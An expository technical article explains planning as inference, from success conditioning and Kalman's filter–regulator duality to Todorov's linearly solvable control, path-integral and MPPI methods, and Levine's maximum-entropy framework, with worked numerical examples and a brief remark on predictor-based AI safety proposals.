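# Planning as Inference: When Prediction and Control Can Be Exchanged

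## Prediction, planning and the ways to turn one into the other

Planning as inference is a family of methods for choosing actions by probabilistic reasoning. The planner takes a model that predicts how events usually unfold, supposes that a desired outcome has occurred, and works out which actions probably led to it. Those actions become the plan. Some hard inference problems also become easier when treated as control problems. Engineers have known one exact case of this connection since 1960, when Rudolf Kalman showed that estimating the hidden state of a linear system and steering such a system lead to the same equations. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) lists later names for the connection, including maximum entropy reinforcement learning and KL-divergence control.

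The subject matters outside control theory because many AI systems start out as predictors, such as language models that predict text and video models that predict frames. If a short procedure can make such a model choose actions for their effects, the usual division between a model of the world and an agent acting in it is less clear than it seems.

### A problem with one decision

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act well from experience. A state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is what the decision-maker does in it. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a number called the reward. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward over that run. Because chance usually affects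 the return, the standard aim is a high expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

Suppose a problem has one state and one decision. A safe action always returns 1. A risky action returns 5 with probability 0.3 and −5 with probability 0.7, so its average return is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2. In the past, somebody chose between the two by tossing a fair coin and earned −0.5 per episode on average. Anyone who knows these numbers and wants a high average should take the safe action every time.

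A world model gives the probability of what happens next, with or without a specified action. With the action specified, the model for this problem assigns probability 1 to the safe action's only outcome, and 0.3 and 0.7 to the risky action's two outcomes. Without a specified action, the model must also predict the action, and it assigns 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35 to the three possible episodes. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers use the term loosely, for everything from video predictors to implicit predictive structure inside large policies. The survey's own definition is narrower and excludes models that merely generate plausible video.

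A planner is a procedure that selects actions by their predicted consequences. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the planner queries a simulator to compare what different actions would lead to. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls the world model descriptive and the planner normative, and keeps them apart so that when a system fails, engineers can tell whether its predictions were wrong or its objective or search was. One model can also serve many planners. For example, a gambler who must repay a debt of 5 tonight, and who gains nothing from a smaller sum, should take the risky action even though the probabilities have not changed.

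Over several steps the two ingredients multiply. Write s for states, a for actions and π for the policy. The probability of an episode is then

p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

A model that learns to predict whole recorded episodes learns this product, which mixes the habits of whoever acted with how the world works. Planning with such a model means replacing the π factors and keeping the others fixed.

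### Supposing that things went well

Conditioning means restricting a probability distribution to the cases in which some event holds, then rescaling what remains so that it sums to 1. Bayes' rule gives the result for the actions:

P(action | event) = P(event | action) × P(action) / P(event)

The prior is the distribution over actions before conditioning on an event, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. Suppose the event is a return of at least 1. Its probability under the coin-tossing policy is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, so the posterior probability of the safe action is 0.5 / 0.65, or about 0.77. If the event is a return of exactly 5, the posterior probability of the risky action is 1, because only that action can produce it.

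| Action | Return | Share of past episodes | Share, given a return of at least 1 | Share, given a return of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Risky | 5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1 |
| Risky | −5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

A new policy that copies the posterior conditioned on a return of at least 1 earns about 0.31 on average, which is better than the coin but well below the available return of 1. Conditioning on a return of 5 produces a worse policy, which gambles every time and earns −2 on average.

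The gap comes from luck, since the past episodes that returned at least 1 average 1.92 only because every gamble in that group happened to win. Russo (2026) writes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that a policy that imitates the actions from successful episodes "cannot re-create the luck". Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe the same problem in a gamble with three actions. The safe action always returns 1, but a third of the recorded episodes that ended with exactly 1 came from a bet that returns −2.5 on average. Even with more data, a policy copied from those episodes averages −0.17.

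Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the rate of success. This does not contradict the earlier result. Conditioning on a return of 5 raises the chance of getting 5 from 0.15 to 0.3, but it lowers the average return because "the return was 5" was a poor stand-in for what the decision-maker wanted.

The answer also depends on past habits. If the earlier chooser had gambled nine times in ten, conditioning on a return of at least 1 would put a probability of 0.73 on the gamble, even though the safe action meets that target every time and the gamble meets it three times in ten. When the actions differ only slightly, conditioning barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two slot-machine arms succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and past play was split evenly between them. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of choosing them to 0.495 and 0.505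 respectively, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, one per cent of the improvement available from always pulling the better arm.

The usual measure of how far a distribution has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and an old one Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over cases drawn from P, measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. Moving from the coin toss to constant gambling gives a divergence of log 2, which is 0.69 nats or exactly 1 bit. Moving from the coin toss to the mixture of 0.77 and 0.23 gives 0.15 nats. The order of the two distributions matters. Moving from constant gambling to the coin toss gives an infinite divergence, because the coin toss sometimes selects an action that has zero probability under constant gambling.

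One can also compute the divergence over whole episodes, including both actions and results. For conditioning, it then equals −log P(event), which for a return of 5 is −log 0.15, or 1.90 nats. Of this, 0.69 nats comes from the change of action. The other 1.20 nats arises because conditioning raises the gamble's probability of paying off from 0.3 to 1. A decision-maker can change the action but not this probability.

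Conditioning on a variable is different from intervening on it. Intervening means setting the variable from outside, so that its value is not evidence about its usual causes. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, writes the result of an intervention as P(Y | H, do(A = a)), the probability of outcome Y, given the history H, if something external sets the action to a. When a fair coin picked the past actions, a gamble has the same 0.3 probability of winning whether it is observed or imposed. If the earlier gambler had secret tips and bet only on good days, the record would show a higher win rate than a newcomer could expect.

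### Two ways to get a plan out of a predictor

The most direct way to turn prediction into planning is to give the world model each available action, work out the average return it predicts, and take the action with the highest. Here that means comparing 1 with −2. *One-Off Decisions*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, gives this as the rational rule for an agent that acts for a single step. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the version for longer problems. The program looks ahead from each possible action to each possible next state, adds up rewards and estimated future value, picks the best action, and starts again once it reaches the next state.

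The method requires a model that takes an action as input and a way to score results. The computation also grows quickly with the number of steps. With two actions available at each of twenty steps, there are 1,048,576 action sequences, not counting the branches added by chance events. Sutton and Barto give the example of TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program. Deeper search produced better moves but took longer, and with only seconds per move, the program could search selectively and just a few steps ahead.

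The other conversion works even if nobody can specify an action to the model. The model generates complete episodes, actions included, and the planner discards every episode that misses the goal and takes the action from one that remains. This is rejection sampling, a basic way of drawing from a conditional distribution. The online textbook chapter *social cognition* introduces it with a factory whose tester discards faulty widgets, then uses the same few lines of code for a person choosing a button on a vending machine. Sally wants a cookie. Button a gives one 10 per cent of the time and button b 90 per cent of the time, and before thinking about it she is equally likely to press either. Of the imagined presses that produce a cookie, nine-tenths are presses of b, so she presses b with probability 0.9 and gets her cookie 82 per cent of the time. If she compared the two buttons and always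 pressed b, she would get it 90 per cent of the time. The chapter notes the shortfall and calls her choice "soft-max optimal", meaning that better actions are more probable but worse ones are still sometimes chosen.

Suppose the model generates episodes until one succeeds, and each succeeds independently with probability p. Let N be the expected number of draws up to and including the first success. The first draw fails with probability 1 − p, and the search then starts again from scratch, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. In the small problem, a return of at least 1 takes about 1.5 draws on average, and a return of 5 takes about 6.7. When p is small, there is roughly a 37 per cent chance that 1/p draws all fail. The expected number of draws is also the exponential of the divergence over whole episodes. For a return of 5, the divergence is 1.90, and e to the power 1.90 is about 6.7.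 Each further bit of improbability doubles the expected number of draws.

Long plans make this severe. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025) considers a program whose many generated parts must all be correct. If there are twenty parts and each comes out right half the time, a system that regenerates the whole program after every failure needs about a million attempts. A system that retries each part until it works needs only about forty attempts at single parts. This requires checking each part before starting the next, which is impossible when a plan can be judged only at the end.

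According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), if outputs that break a constraint are discarded, those that remain follow the language model's own conditional distribution, but there is no guarantee on how many must be discarded first. The common alternative blocks, at every step, any next word that would break the constraint. This wastes far less computation, but the resulting text no longer follows that conditional distribution.

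### What "interchangeable" can mean

Statements that planning and prediction are interchangeable cover at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The most ambitious claim is that the two problems have the same answer, so solving the inference problem also solves the control problem. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, say that this relationship is clearest in linear systems with quadratic costs, the setting of Kalman's result. Levine gets a more general version by adding an invented yes/no variable that is more likely to be "yes" when the reward is higher. Conditioning on "yes" matches standard planning when the outcome of each action is certain. When outcomes are partly random, the same calculation favours risky actions, for much the same reason that conditioning on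 a return of 5 did above.

A more modest claim is that the same algorithm solves both problems. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, such as finding the single most probable sequence or averaging over all of them. They argue that planning is a distinct type of inference. Each type is defined by an optimisation problem, and planning has its own weighting of the entropy terms, which measure how spread out a distribution is. Approximate inference techniques still work for planning, but the usual types of inference can give different solutions and are adequate only where chance plays a small part.

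The claim most relevant to current AI is that one trained model can both predict and plan. *UniMASK* (2022) demonstrates this directly by training a single network to fill in randomly hidden portions of recorded episodes. Depending on what is revealed to it, the network can imitate past behaviour, propose actions for a given goal or reward, predict the next state, or infer which actions led to a known end state.

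Yu's analysis shows that such a model can be used in different ways. A system might first predict a future and then infer the action that goes with it. If it learned both steps perfectly from the same recorded behaviour, its actions, averaged over its predicted futures, would exactly follow the policy that produced the recordings. In the safe/risky problem it would keep tossing the coin and earning −0.5, although it contains everything needed to earn 1. Doing better requires holding each candidate action fixed and comparing the results, and it must be possible to tell from the recorded behaviour what those actions would cause.

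This bears on the AI safety proposal that developers build advanced AI as a predictor rather than an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restricts such a system's output to estimates of conditional probabilities, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, separate predicting the consequences of actions from choosing outputs in order to influence them. But conditional probabilities are exactly what both conversions take as input. A loop over actions or a filter over samples is a few lines of code, and Bengio and colleagues accept that people may use their predictor as part of an agentic system. Even without that code, a well-phrased question might go some way towards turning prediction into planning. An honest and perfectly calibrated answer to "Given that the return was 5, what did the player do?" is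 that the player gambled, and a reader who takes it as advice will lose 2 on average. It remains unclear whether a predictor can be useful enough to consult about actions without the combination of predictor, query and user amounting to a planner, and, if it cannot, how much safety comes from keeping goals out of the predictor.

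## Control problems that are exactly estimation problems: Kalman and Todorov

Kalman's 1960 result connects two standard engineering tasks. A filter estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, for example an aircraft's position from radar readings. A regulator pushes a state towards zero at the lowest total cost, for example by returning an aircraft to its course without burning too much fuel. If the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic, the same type of equation gives the best design for both.

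### One recursion for the filter and the regulator

Control theorists write x for the state and u for the control. The regulator's system moves according to

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Cεₖ

where ε is random noise and A, B and C are fixed matrices. Each step costs ½xᵀQx + ½uᵀRu, so Q sets the price of deviation and R the price of control. Under the best control, the cost still to come is ½xᵀVₖx plus a constant due to the noise. The best control is u = −Lₖx. Course slides by Todorov (2014) give the recursion, which starts at the final step and works backwards:

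Lₖ = (R + BᵀVₖ₊₁B)⁻¹BᵀVₖ₊₁A

Vₖ = Q + AᵀVₖ₊₁(A − BLₖ)

The filter's system has no control, and its state is hidden. At each step an instrument reports Hxₖ plus noise with covariance DDᵀ. Let Σₖ be the covariance of the error in predicting xₖ, and let Kₖ be the weight that the next prediction gives to the measurement. This recursion runs forwards:

Kₖ = AΣₖHᵀ(DDᵀ + HΣₖHᵀ)⁻¹

Σₖ₊₁ = CCᵀ + (A − KₖH)ΣₖAᵀ

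Both are forms of the Riccati equation, and these substitutions turn one into the other:

| Regulator | Filter |
|---|---|
| V, how steeply the remaining cost rises | Σ, error covariance |
| A, dynamics | Aᵀ |
| B, effect of the control | Hᵀ, from the measurement |
| R, price of control | DDᵀ, measurement noise |
| Q, price of deviation | CCᵀ, noise in the dynamics |
| Time runs backwards from the end | Time runs forwards from the start |

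Suppose every quantity is a single number and A, B, C, D, H, Q and R all equal 1. Both recursions then replace the current value V with 1 + V/(1 + V). Starting from 0, they produce 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618. The nth number produced describes the regulator's cost with n steps left and is also the filter's error variance after n steps. In the long run, the regulator cancels 62 per cent of any deviation at each step, and the filter moves its estimate 62 per cent of the way from the prediction to the new measurement.

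The reason for the match becomes clear if one treats the filter's weights as controls. Take a one-dimensional system and estimate its final state xₙ from a starting guess and a weighted sum of the measurements, with weight wₖ on measurement k. Let gₖ be the amount by which a unit error in the state at step k would carry through to the final error. At the end gₙ = 1, and working backwards

gₖ = Agₖ₊₁ − Hwₖ

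because the measurement at step k picks up part of the error and the weight subtracts it. The noises are independent, so their contributions to the mean squared error add up:

g₀²Σ₀ + ∑(C²gₖ₊₁² + D²wₖ²)

This is the objective of a regulator problem with state g and control w. Noise in the dynamics penalizes g, and measurement noise penalizes w. With all the constants equal to 1, a starting variance of 1 and one measurement, the total is (1 − w)² + 1 + w². It is minimized at w = ½, where it equals 1.5, the same value the recursion gave. *A Unified Control Theory Derivation of Discrete-Time Linear Ensemble Kalman Filters* (2026) uses the matrix version of this argument to derive the Kalman filter.

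Kalman and Bucy (1961) called the connection the Duality Principle and described it as a link between stochastic filtering and deterministic control. *Least-Squares State Estimation, LQR and LQ-Tracking* (2026) finds it "not compelling" to call the two problems duals, because the regulator needs only the current state, whereas the filter has dynamics of its own. This is a fair objection to treating the regulator and the filter as exact counterparts, but it does not affect the calculation above, in which the mean squared error of an estimate equals the cost of a control sequence.

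### Why the table does not extend to nonlinear systems

In *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (2008), Emanuel Todorov called Kalman's duality "an artifact of the LQG setting", meaning linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. One difficulty is that the duality uses the transpose of the matrix A, and when a nonlinear function a(x) replaces Ax, there is no obvious counterpart to Aᵀx.

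Todorov thought the pairing of V with Σ was the deeper problem. A general link between costs and probabilities would make a state's probability proportional to exp(−cost). A cost of ½Vx² would then correspond to a Gaussian with variance 1/V, so a steeper cost would give a narrower distribution. In the example above, a V of 1.618 should pair with a variance of 0.618, but Kalman's table pairs it with 1.618.

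Todorov's fix uses the information filter, a version of the Kalman filter that tracks the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹. In continuous time, its equation matches the regulator's if V corresponds to Σ⁻¹ and A to −A. Control now corresponds to noise in the dynamics, and the state cost corresponds to the measurement. Suppose an instrument reads zero at every moment. States far from zero make those readings unlikely, so they have a high cost. This correspondence doesn't depend on a transpose, and Todorov extended it to nonlinear systems.

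Kim and Mehta (2024), in *Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control*, disagree with Todorov about what had blocked a nonlinear version of Kalman's duality, and blame the reversal of time. In a nonlinear problem, the best weight on a measurement may depend on earlier readings. The control must then use information that accumulates forwards in time while the system it controls runs backwards. Linear Gaussian problems avoid this conflict because the best weights can be fixed in advance. Kim and Mehta resolve it with a backward stochastic differential equation, whose solution at each moment depends only on the observations so far. This extends Kalman's duality to hidden Markov models with a standard kind of measurement noise. Todorov was therefore right that the transposes do not carry over, but Kalman's duality does have a nonlinear generalisation. However, it turns an estimation problem into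 a control problem, and a planner needs the opposite.

### Paying to change the odds

Todorov had already found a class of control problems that can be converted into estimation problems, which is the direction a planner needs. His 2006 paper, *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, starts from the passive dynamics p(x′|x), the probability that the system moves from state x to state x′ if nobody intervenes. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives as examples of passive dynamics the physics of a cart and pole with the motor off and a random walk on a grid.

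In an ordinary decision problem, the controller picks from a list of actions. Here it picks the probabilities of the next state directly, as a distribution u(x′). It pays a state cost q(x) for being in x, plus KL(u‖p), the divergence of its chosen distribution from the passive one. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from x onwards. Then

v(x) = q(x) + min over u of [KL(u‖p) + ∑u(x′)v(x′)]

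where the sum runs over possible next states. Now define z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which Todorov calls the desirability of a state. It is close to 1 when little cost lies ahead and close to 0 when a lot does. Since v(x′) = −log z(x′), the bracket becomes

∑u(x′) log[u(x′) / (p(x′|x)z(x′))]

This would be a KL divergence if the products p(x′|x)z(x′) summed to 1. Call their actual sum M(x). Dividing by M(x) inside the logarithm, and correcting for it outside, turns the bracket into

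KL(u ‖ pz/M) − log M(x)

Only the divergence depends on u, and its smallest value is zero, when the two distributions are equal. The best choice is therefore

u(x′) = p(x′|x)z(x′) / M(x)

and the remaining cost is v(x) = q(x) − log M(x). Taking exp of minus both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) ∑p(x′|x)z(x′)

The minimisation has disappeared, and what remains is linear in z.

Suppose a state has two successors, equally likely under the passive dynamics, with remaining costs of 0 and 2. Their desirabilities are 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135. The sum M is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.135 = 0.568, so the controller should give the first successor a probability of 0.5/0.568 = 0.88. The total cost is then 0.57, made up of 0.33 in divergence and 0.24 in expected future cost. The total would be 1 if the controller left the passive dynamics unchanged, and log 2 = 0.69 if it always chose the first successor.

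Because z(x) sums over successor states, a state is better when it has several good ways forward. In a shortest-path example in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), both moves from one state lead to the goal equally fast, so the controller leaves the random walk unchanged and the control cost is zero. Another state has only one good exit, and forcing the system through it adds 0.6 to the cost. Todorov describes this as a preference for error tolerance.

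Linearity also saves computation. Todorov computed path lengths on a map of 190,914 internet routers by assigning a penalty of 40 to every step spent away from the destination. When he rounded the answers down, they matched every shortest path length exactly, and the computation was about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard method. He had not yet thoroughly compared his method with specialised shortest-path algorithms.

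### The same numbers from a hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model describes a state that nobody sees directly, which changes according to p(x′|x) and produces a measurement at each step. The backward message r(x, t) is the probability of all the measurements from time t onwards, given that the state at time t is x. It is the probability of the present measurement multiplied by the average message one step later:

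r(x, t) = P(yₜ|x) ∑p(x′|x)r(x′, t + 1)

Suppose the measurement is a light that shows green with probability exp(−q(x)), and it shows green every time. The backward message then satisfies exactly the equation for z. The desirability of a state is the probability that the uncontrolled system, starting there, gets a green light at every step to the end. (This requires q to be zero or positive, since a probability cannot exceed 1.)

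The best control makes each next state as likely as it is among uncontrolled runs that get only green lights. In the example with two successors, about 500 of 1,000 uncontrolled runs go each way. All 500 on the lower-cost side stay green, as do about 68 on the higher-cost side, so the best control chooses the lower-cost side with probability 500/568, or 0.88. Todorov shows that the same holds for whole trajectories. The probability of a path under optimal control is its posterior probability in the estimation problem, with p as the prior and exp(−q) as the likelihood at each step.

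Todorov's controller can change the odds of a gamble, unlike the decision-maker in the safe/risky problem. Making the risky action certain to win would incur a penalty of 1.20 nats, the part of the divergence that came from luck. The posterior is the right policy here because the controller can produce it and the cost function includes the penalty for doing so.

### What the exact match requires

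Both conditions are demanding. An engineer choosing among motor commands usually cannot select an arbitrary distribution over next states. Even in Todorov's class, the controller cannot make a transition that has zero probability under the passive dynamics, which stops it from jumping straight to the goal. As *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (2017) points out, a system that is deterministic when left alone stays deterministic under control, because the controller has no alternative transitions to reweight.

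The KL cost is also part of the problem being solved. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) notes that without it, a controller free to choose the distribution would put all the probability on the lowest-cost state. Multiplying the KL term by a constant λ, often called the temperature, changes the weight of the control cost relative to the other costs. In the two-successor example, halving λ raises the probability of the lower-cost state from 0.88 to 0.98. A penalty of the same form is used in training language models.

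Some ordinary problems that don't fit this form exactly can be closely approximated by one that does. In an example from Todorov's 2009 paper, a machine has 100 possible states of disrepair, and at each of 50 steps its owner chooses one of ten levels of spending on repairs. Todorov chose p and q so that each level of spending cost the same in the new problem as in the original. He then solved the new problem and replaced each optimal distribution with the nearest available action. The resulting policy performed 0.9 per cent worse than the true optimum, compared with 64 per cent worse for a random policy, though he had no general bound on the error.

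In continuous systems, the KL cost becomes the usual energy cost. Over a short time step, noise gives the uncontrolled system a Gaussian spread of next states, and a control signal shifts the centre of that spread. The KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted Gaussians is proportional to the square of the control signal. However, noise and control must act through the same channels, and the control cost must be high wherever noise is weak. Todorov considered this a more serious limit than the form of the cost, because it rules out disturbances that the actuators cannot produce. For example, if a car's only control is the accelerator, the theory does not cover a gust that pushes the car sideways.

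In his 2008 paper, Todorov found a matching control problem for general nonlinear estimation, but a matching estimation problem only for this restricted family of control problems. He conjectured that control problems outside the family may have no matching estimation problem.

### Steering by successful noise

Hilbert Kappen had reached the continuous case from statistical physics in 2005. *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* transforms the cost with an exponential, as Todorov did, and shows that simulation can then find the best control. One runs the system many times with noise but no control, and weights each run by exp(−cost/λ), where λ is the strength of the noise multiplied by the coefficient on control in the cost. The best current control is the weighted average of the runs' first random pushes, so if the low-cost runs mostly began with a push to the left,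 the controller should push left.

Kappen's main example is a particle drifting towards a wall with two narrow openings, at positions +1 and −1, while noise knocks it sideways. With noise strength ν and time T left before the wall, the best sideways control at position x is

u = [tanh(x/νT) − x] / T

Suppose ν = 1 and the particle is at 0.5. With two units of time left, u is −0.13, so the controller pushes the particle back towards the middle, away from the nearer opening. With half a unit left, u is +0.52, so it pushes the particle towards that opening. Without noise, it would do so from the start. With noise, waiting is better because the particle is likely to drift near one of the openings anyway, and nobody can tell in advance which one.

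Uncontrolled simulation can waste almost all its runs. In another of Kappen's examples, with openings further from the centre, most simulated particles hit the wall. Even 100,000 runs left errors of up to about 6 in the estimated cost for some starting points. Kappen then concentrated the simulations around the best noise-free paths and adjusted the weights to correct for this change. With 100 runs for each starting point, the largest error was about 0.1.

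*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces the method from physics into robot learning around 2010, and then to model predictive path integral control (MPPI) in 2016. MPPI runs the simulations in parallel on graphics processors, fast enough for real-time control. Honda (2025), in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, breaks MPPI into three steps. The program generates random variations of its previous plan, simulates each one and computes its cost, then averages them with weights proportional to exp(−cost/λ). The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan, observes its new state and repeats the process.

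Suppose three simulated plans have costs of 1, 2 and 6, and λ is 1. Their weights are 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005, so the third plan barely affects the average. If λ is 0.1, the lowest-cost plan gets nearly all the weight, and the average then depends on very few samples. Honda says that predicting how many samples a task needs remains an open problem.

MPPI keeps the exponential weights but drops most of the conditions that made the theory exact. It works with any dynamics and cost that a computer can simulate, including the abrupt contact of a foot with the ground. *Sampling Strategy Design for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) applies it to a four-legged Unitree robot that walks on flat ground, climbs stairs and steps over a large box. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) combines it with a generative model whose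 predictions depend on the controlled agent's own actions. According to Honda, the MPPI framework alone does not guarantee that the controlled system will be stable. However, *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation–Maximization* (2026) shows that the MPPI update is exactly one round of expectation–maximisation, a standard inference algorithm that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting a model. The paper uses this result to prove that the method converges.

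Older methods of predictive control also fit the probabilistic picture. *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control as Sequential Monte Carlo Inference* (2026) shows that if all control sequences are equally likely beforehand, the classical method finds the most probable sequence, whereas MPPI computes an average over the same distribution. The difference matters when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. If swerving ten degrees left and ten degrees right have the same cost, both are peaks of the distribution, and their average goes straight into the obstacle. Honda calls this mode averaging. The usual remedies are to fit a distribution that can represent the two routes separately, or to change the measure of fit so that the planner settles on one.

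## Planning by conditioning on a success variable

Todorov's controllers can change the probabilities of the next state, subject to a penalty, but most decision-makers can only choose from a list of actions. To turn their problem into inference, researchers add a yes/no variable, now usually called an optimality variable, that is more likely to be "yes" when rewards are higher. They then condition on it being "yes".

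### Early versions

The idea goes back to decision analysis in the 1980s. Researchers had software for belief networks, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and separate software for influence diagrams, which also contain decisions and a value to maximise. Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, showed that belief-network software could do both jobs. He replaced the value with a variable that is true with probability

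(value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Because this formula is linear, the action that makes the variable most likely to be true also has the highest expected value. In Cooper's example, values run from −3 to 7. Given the evidence, one action makes the variable true with probability 0.51, so its expected value is 10 × 0.51 − 3 = 2.1. The other action has a probability of about 0.38 and an expected value of about 0.8.

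Cooper's method computes the probability of success for each action in turn. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, instead entered success as an observation and computed the probability of each action. If all actions have the same prior, Bayes' rule makes each action's posterior proportional to its chance of success, so the most probable action is the best one. With several decisions, the method solves the last one first, replaces its equal priors with the best choice, and then moves to the decision before it.

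This theorem holds even when outcomes depend on chance. In the safe/risky problem, Cooper's formula turns a return of −5 into a success probability of 0, a return of 5 into 1, and the safe return of 1 into 0.6. The safe action succeeds with probability 0.6 and the gamble with probability 0.3, which gives the safe action a posterior probability of 0.67. A planner that takes the most probable action therefore chooses the safe action, while one that samples from the posterior gambles a third of the time.

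The straight-line formula doesn't suit problems with a reward at every step. If each step had its own success variable, the probability that all of them are "yes" would depend on the product of the scaled rewards, but the planner's objective is to maximise their sum. An exponential solves this, because exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) = exp(r₁ + r₂). Linzner and Koeppl (2019), in *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes*, follow Dayan and Hinton (1997) and Toussaint and Storkey (2006) in adding a yes/no variable to the decision process. They set its probability of "yes" to exp(reward).

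Attias (2003) used such a model to find the single most probable course of events. Toussaint and Storkey made the policy a parameter of the model and used expectation–maximisation to maximise the probability of success. Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku regard that method as exact but would call it planning as learning, because it changes the model's parameters, which inference normally leaves fixed. Toussaint and Storkey also treated the length of an episode as random. With a suitable prior over lengths, this reproduces discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.

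### From rewards to a policy

Levine's 2018 tutorial drew this work together, and later papers usually start from his version. It gives each step t a variable Oₜ with

p(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ))

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward meets this requirement without changing the posterior. In the safe/risky problem, subtracting 5 gives a "yes" probability of 1 for a winning gamble, 0.018 for the safe action and 0.00005 for a losing gamble.

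Now suppose that every step came out "yes". If all actions have equal priors, the posterior is

p(episode | all "yes") ∝ p(s₁) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) × exp(total reward)

where the product runs over the steps and ∝ means "proportional to". An episode is therefore probable if it could easily happen and if it pays well. Levine points out that the equal priors cost no generality, because one can express any other prior by adding its logarithm to the reward.

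This is a distribution over whole episodes, and a planner needs a rule for each state. Levine gets one from backward messages, the same device that links Todorov's desirability to the hidden Markov model. Let βₜ(s, a) be the probability that every step from t to the end comes out "yes", starting from state s with action a. Let βₜ(s) be the same probability before the action is known, which is the average of βₜ(s, a) over the actions. Working back from the last step,

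βₜ(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × ∑ p(s′ | s, a) βₜ₊₁(s′)

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of an action is proportional to its message:

p(a | s, "yes" from t onwards) ∝ βₜ(s, a)

Earlier steps drop out because the current state already contains everything about the past that affects the future.

For example, suppose a robot can enter either of two rooms at no cost, and each room has two exits. In the left-hand room, both exits cost 2. In the right-hand room, one exit costs 1.5 and the other costs 6. Each left-hand route has weight exp(−2) = 0.135, for a total of 0.271. The right-hand routes have weights of 0.223 and 0.002, for a total of 0.226. The policy therefore enters the left-hand room with probability 0.55, although the lowest-cost route is on the right.

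### Maximum-entropy control

The robot's preference for the left-hand room is not a mistake in the inference. It is the right answer to a slightly different control problem. To find out which problem, Levine takes the KL divergence from the episodes that a policy produces to the posterior over episodes. If every action has a certain outcome, the terms for the dynamics cancel, and making the divergence as small as possible means maximising

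expected total reward + expected total entropy of the policy

The entropy of the policy in a state is −∑ π(a | s) log π(a | s). It is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if it chooses all actions with equal probability. Maximum-entropy control maximises the expected sum of rewards and policy entropies over time, and the posterior policy solves this problem exactly when the outcomes of actions are deterministic.

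In the robot example, the left-hand room has a reward of −2, but choosing between its two exits with equal probability adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 of entropy. This brings its total to −1.31, compared with −1.49 for the right-hand room. As in Todorov's problems, a state with several good ways forward gets a higher value than a state with only one.

A temperature α controls the size of this effect. Dividing all rewards by α before taking the exponential is equivalent to multiplying the entropy term by α. At α = 0.1, the robot enters the right-hand room with probability 0.99, and as α approaches 0, the policy approaches the ordinary optimum.

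In logarithms, the recursion looks much like dynamic programming. Write Q(s, a) for log β(s, a) and V(s) for log β(s), and leave out the constant that comes from the equal priors. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log ∑ exp Q(s, a)

Standard dynamic programming uses the same equation for Q, but sets V(s) to the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of that maximum, and the two are nearly equal when one action is far better than the rest.

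### What happens when outcomes depend on luck

If an action can lead to several states, the recursion for Q becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where E is the average over possible next states. The exponential gives the best outcomes enormous weight, which is where the preference for risky actions comes from.

In the safe/risky problem, the safe action has a weight of exp(1) = 2.72, and the gamble has a weight of 0.3 × exp(5) + 0.7 × exp(−5) = 44.53. The posterior probability of gambling is therefore 44.53 / (2.72 + 44.53) = 0.94. Following this policy loses 1.83 per episode on average, while choosing between the two actions by coin toss loses only 0.5.

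The calculation is correct, but conditioning on "yes", like conditioning on a return of 5, changes the probability of a lucky outcome as well as the probabilities of the actions. Given that the decision-maker gambled and the answer was "yes", the gamble paid off with probability 0.9999. The posterior policy is suited to a world where the gamble pays off that often.

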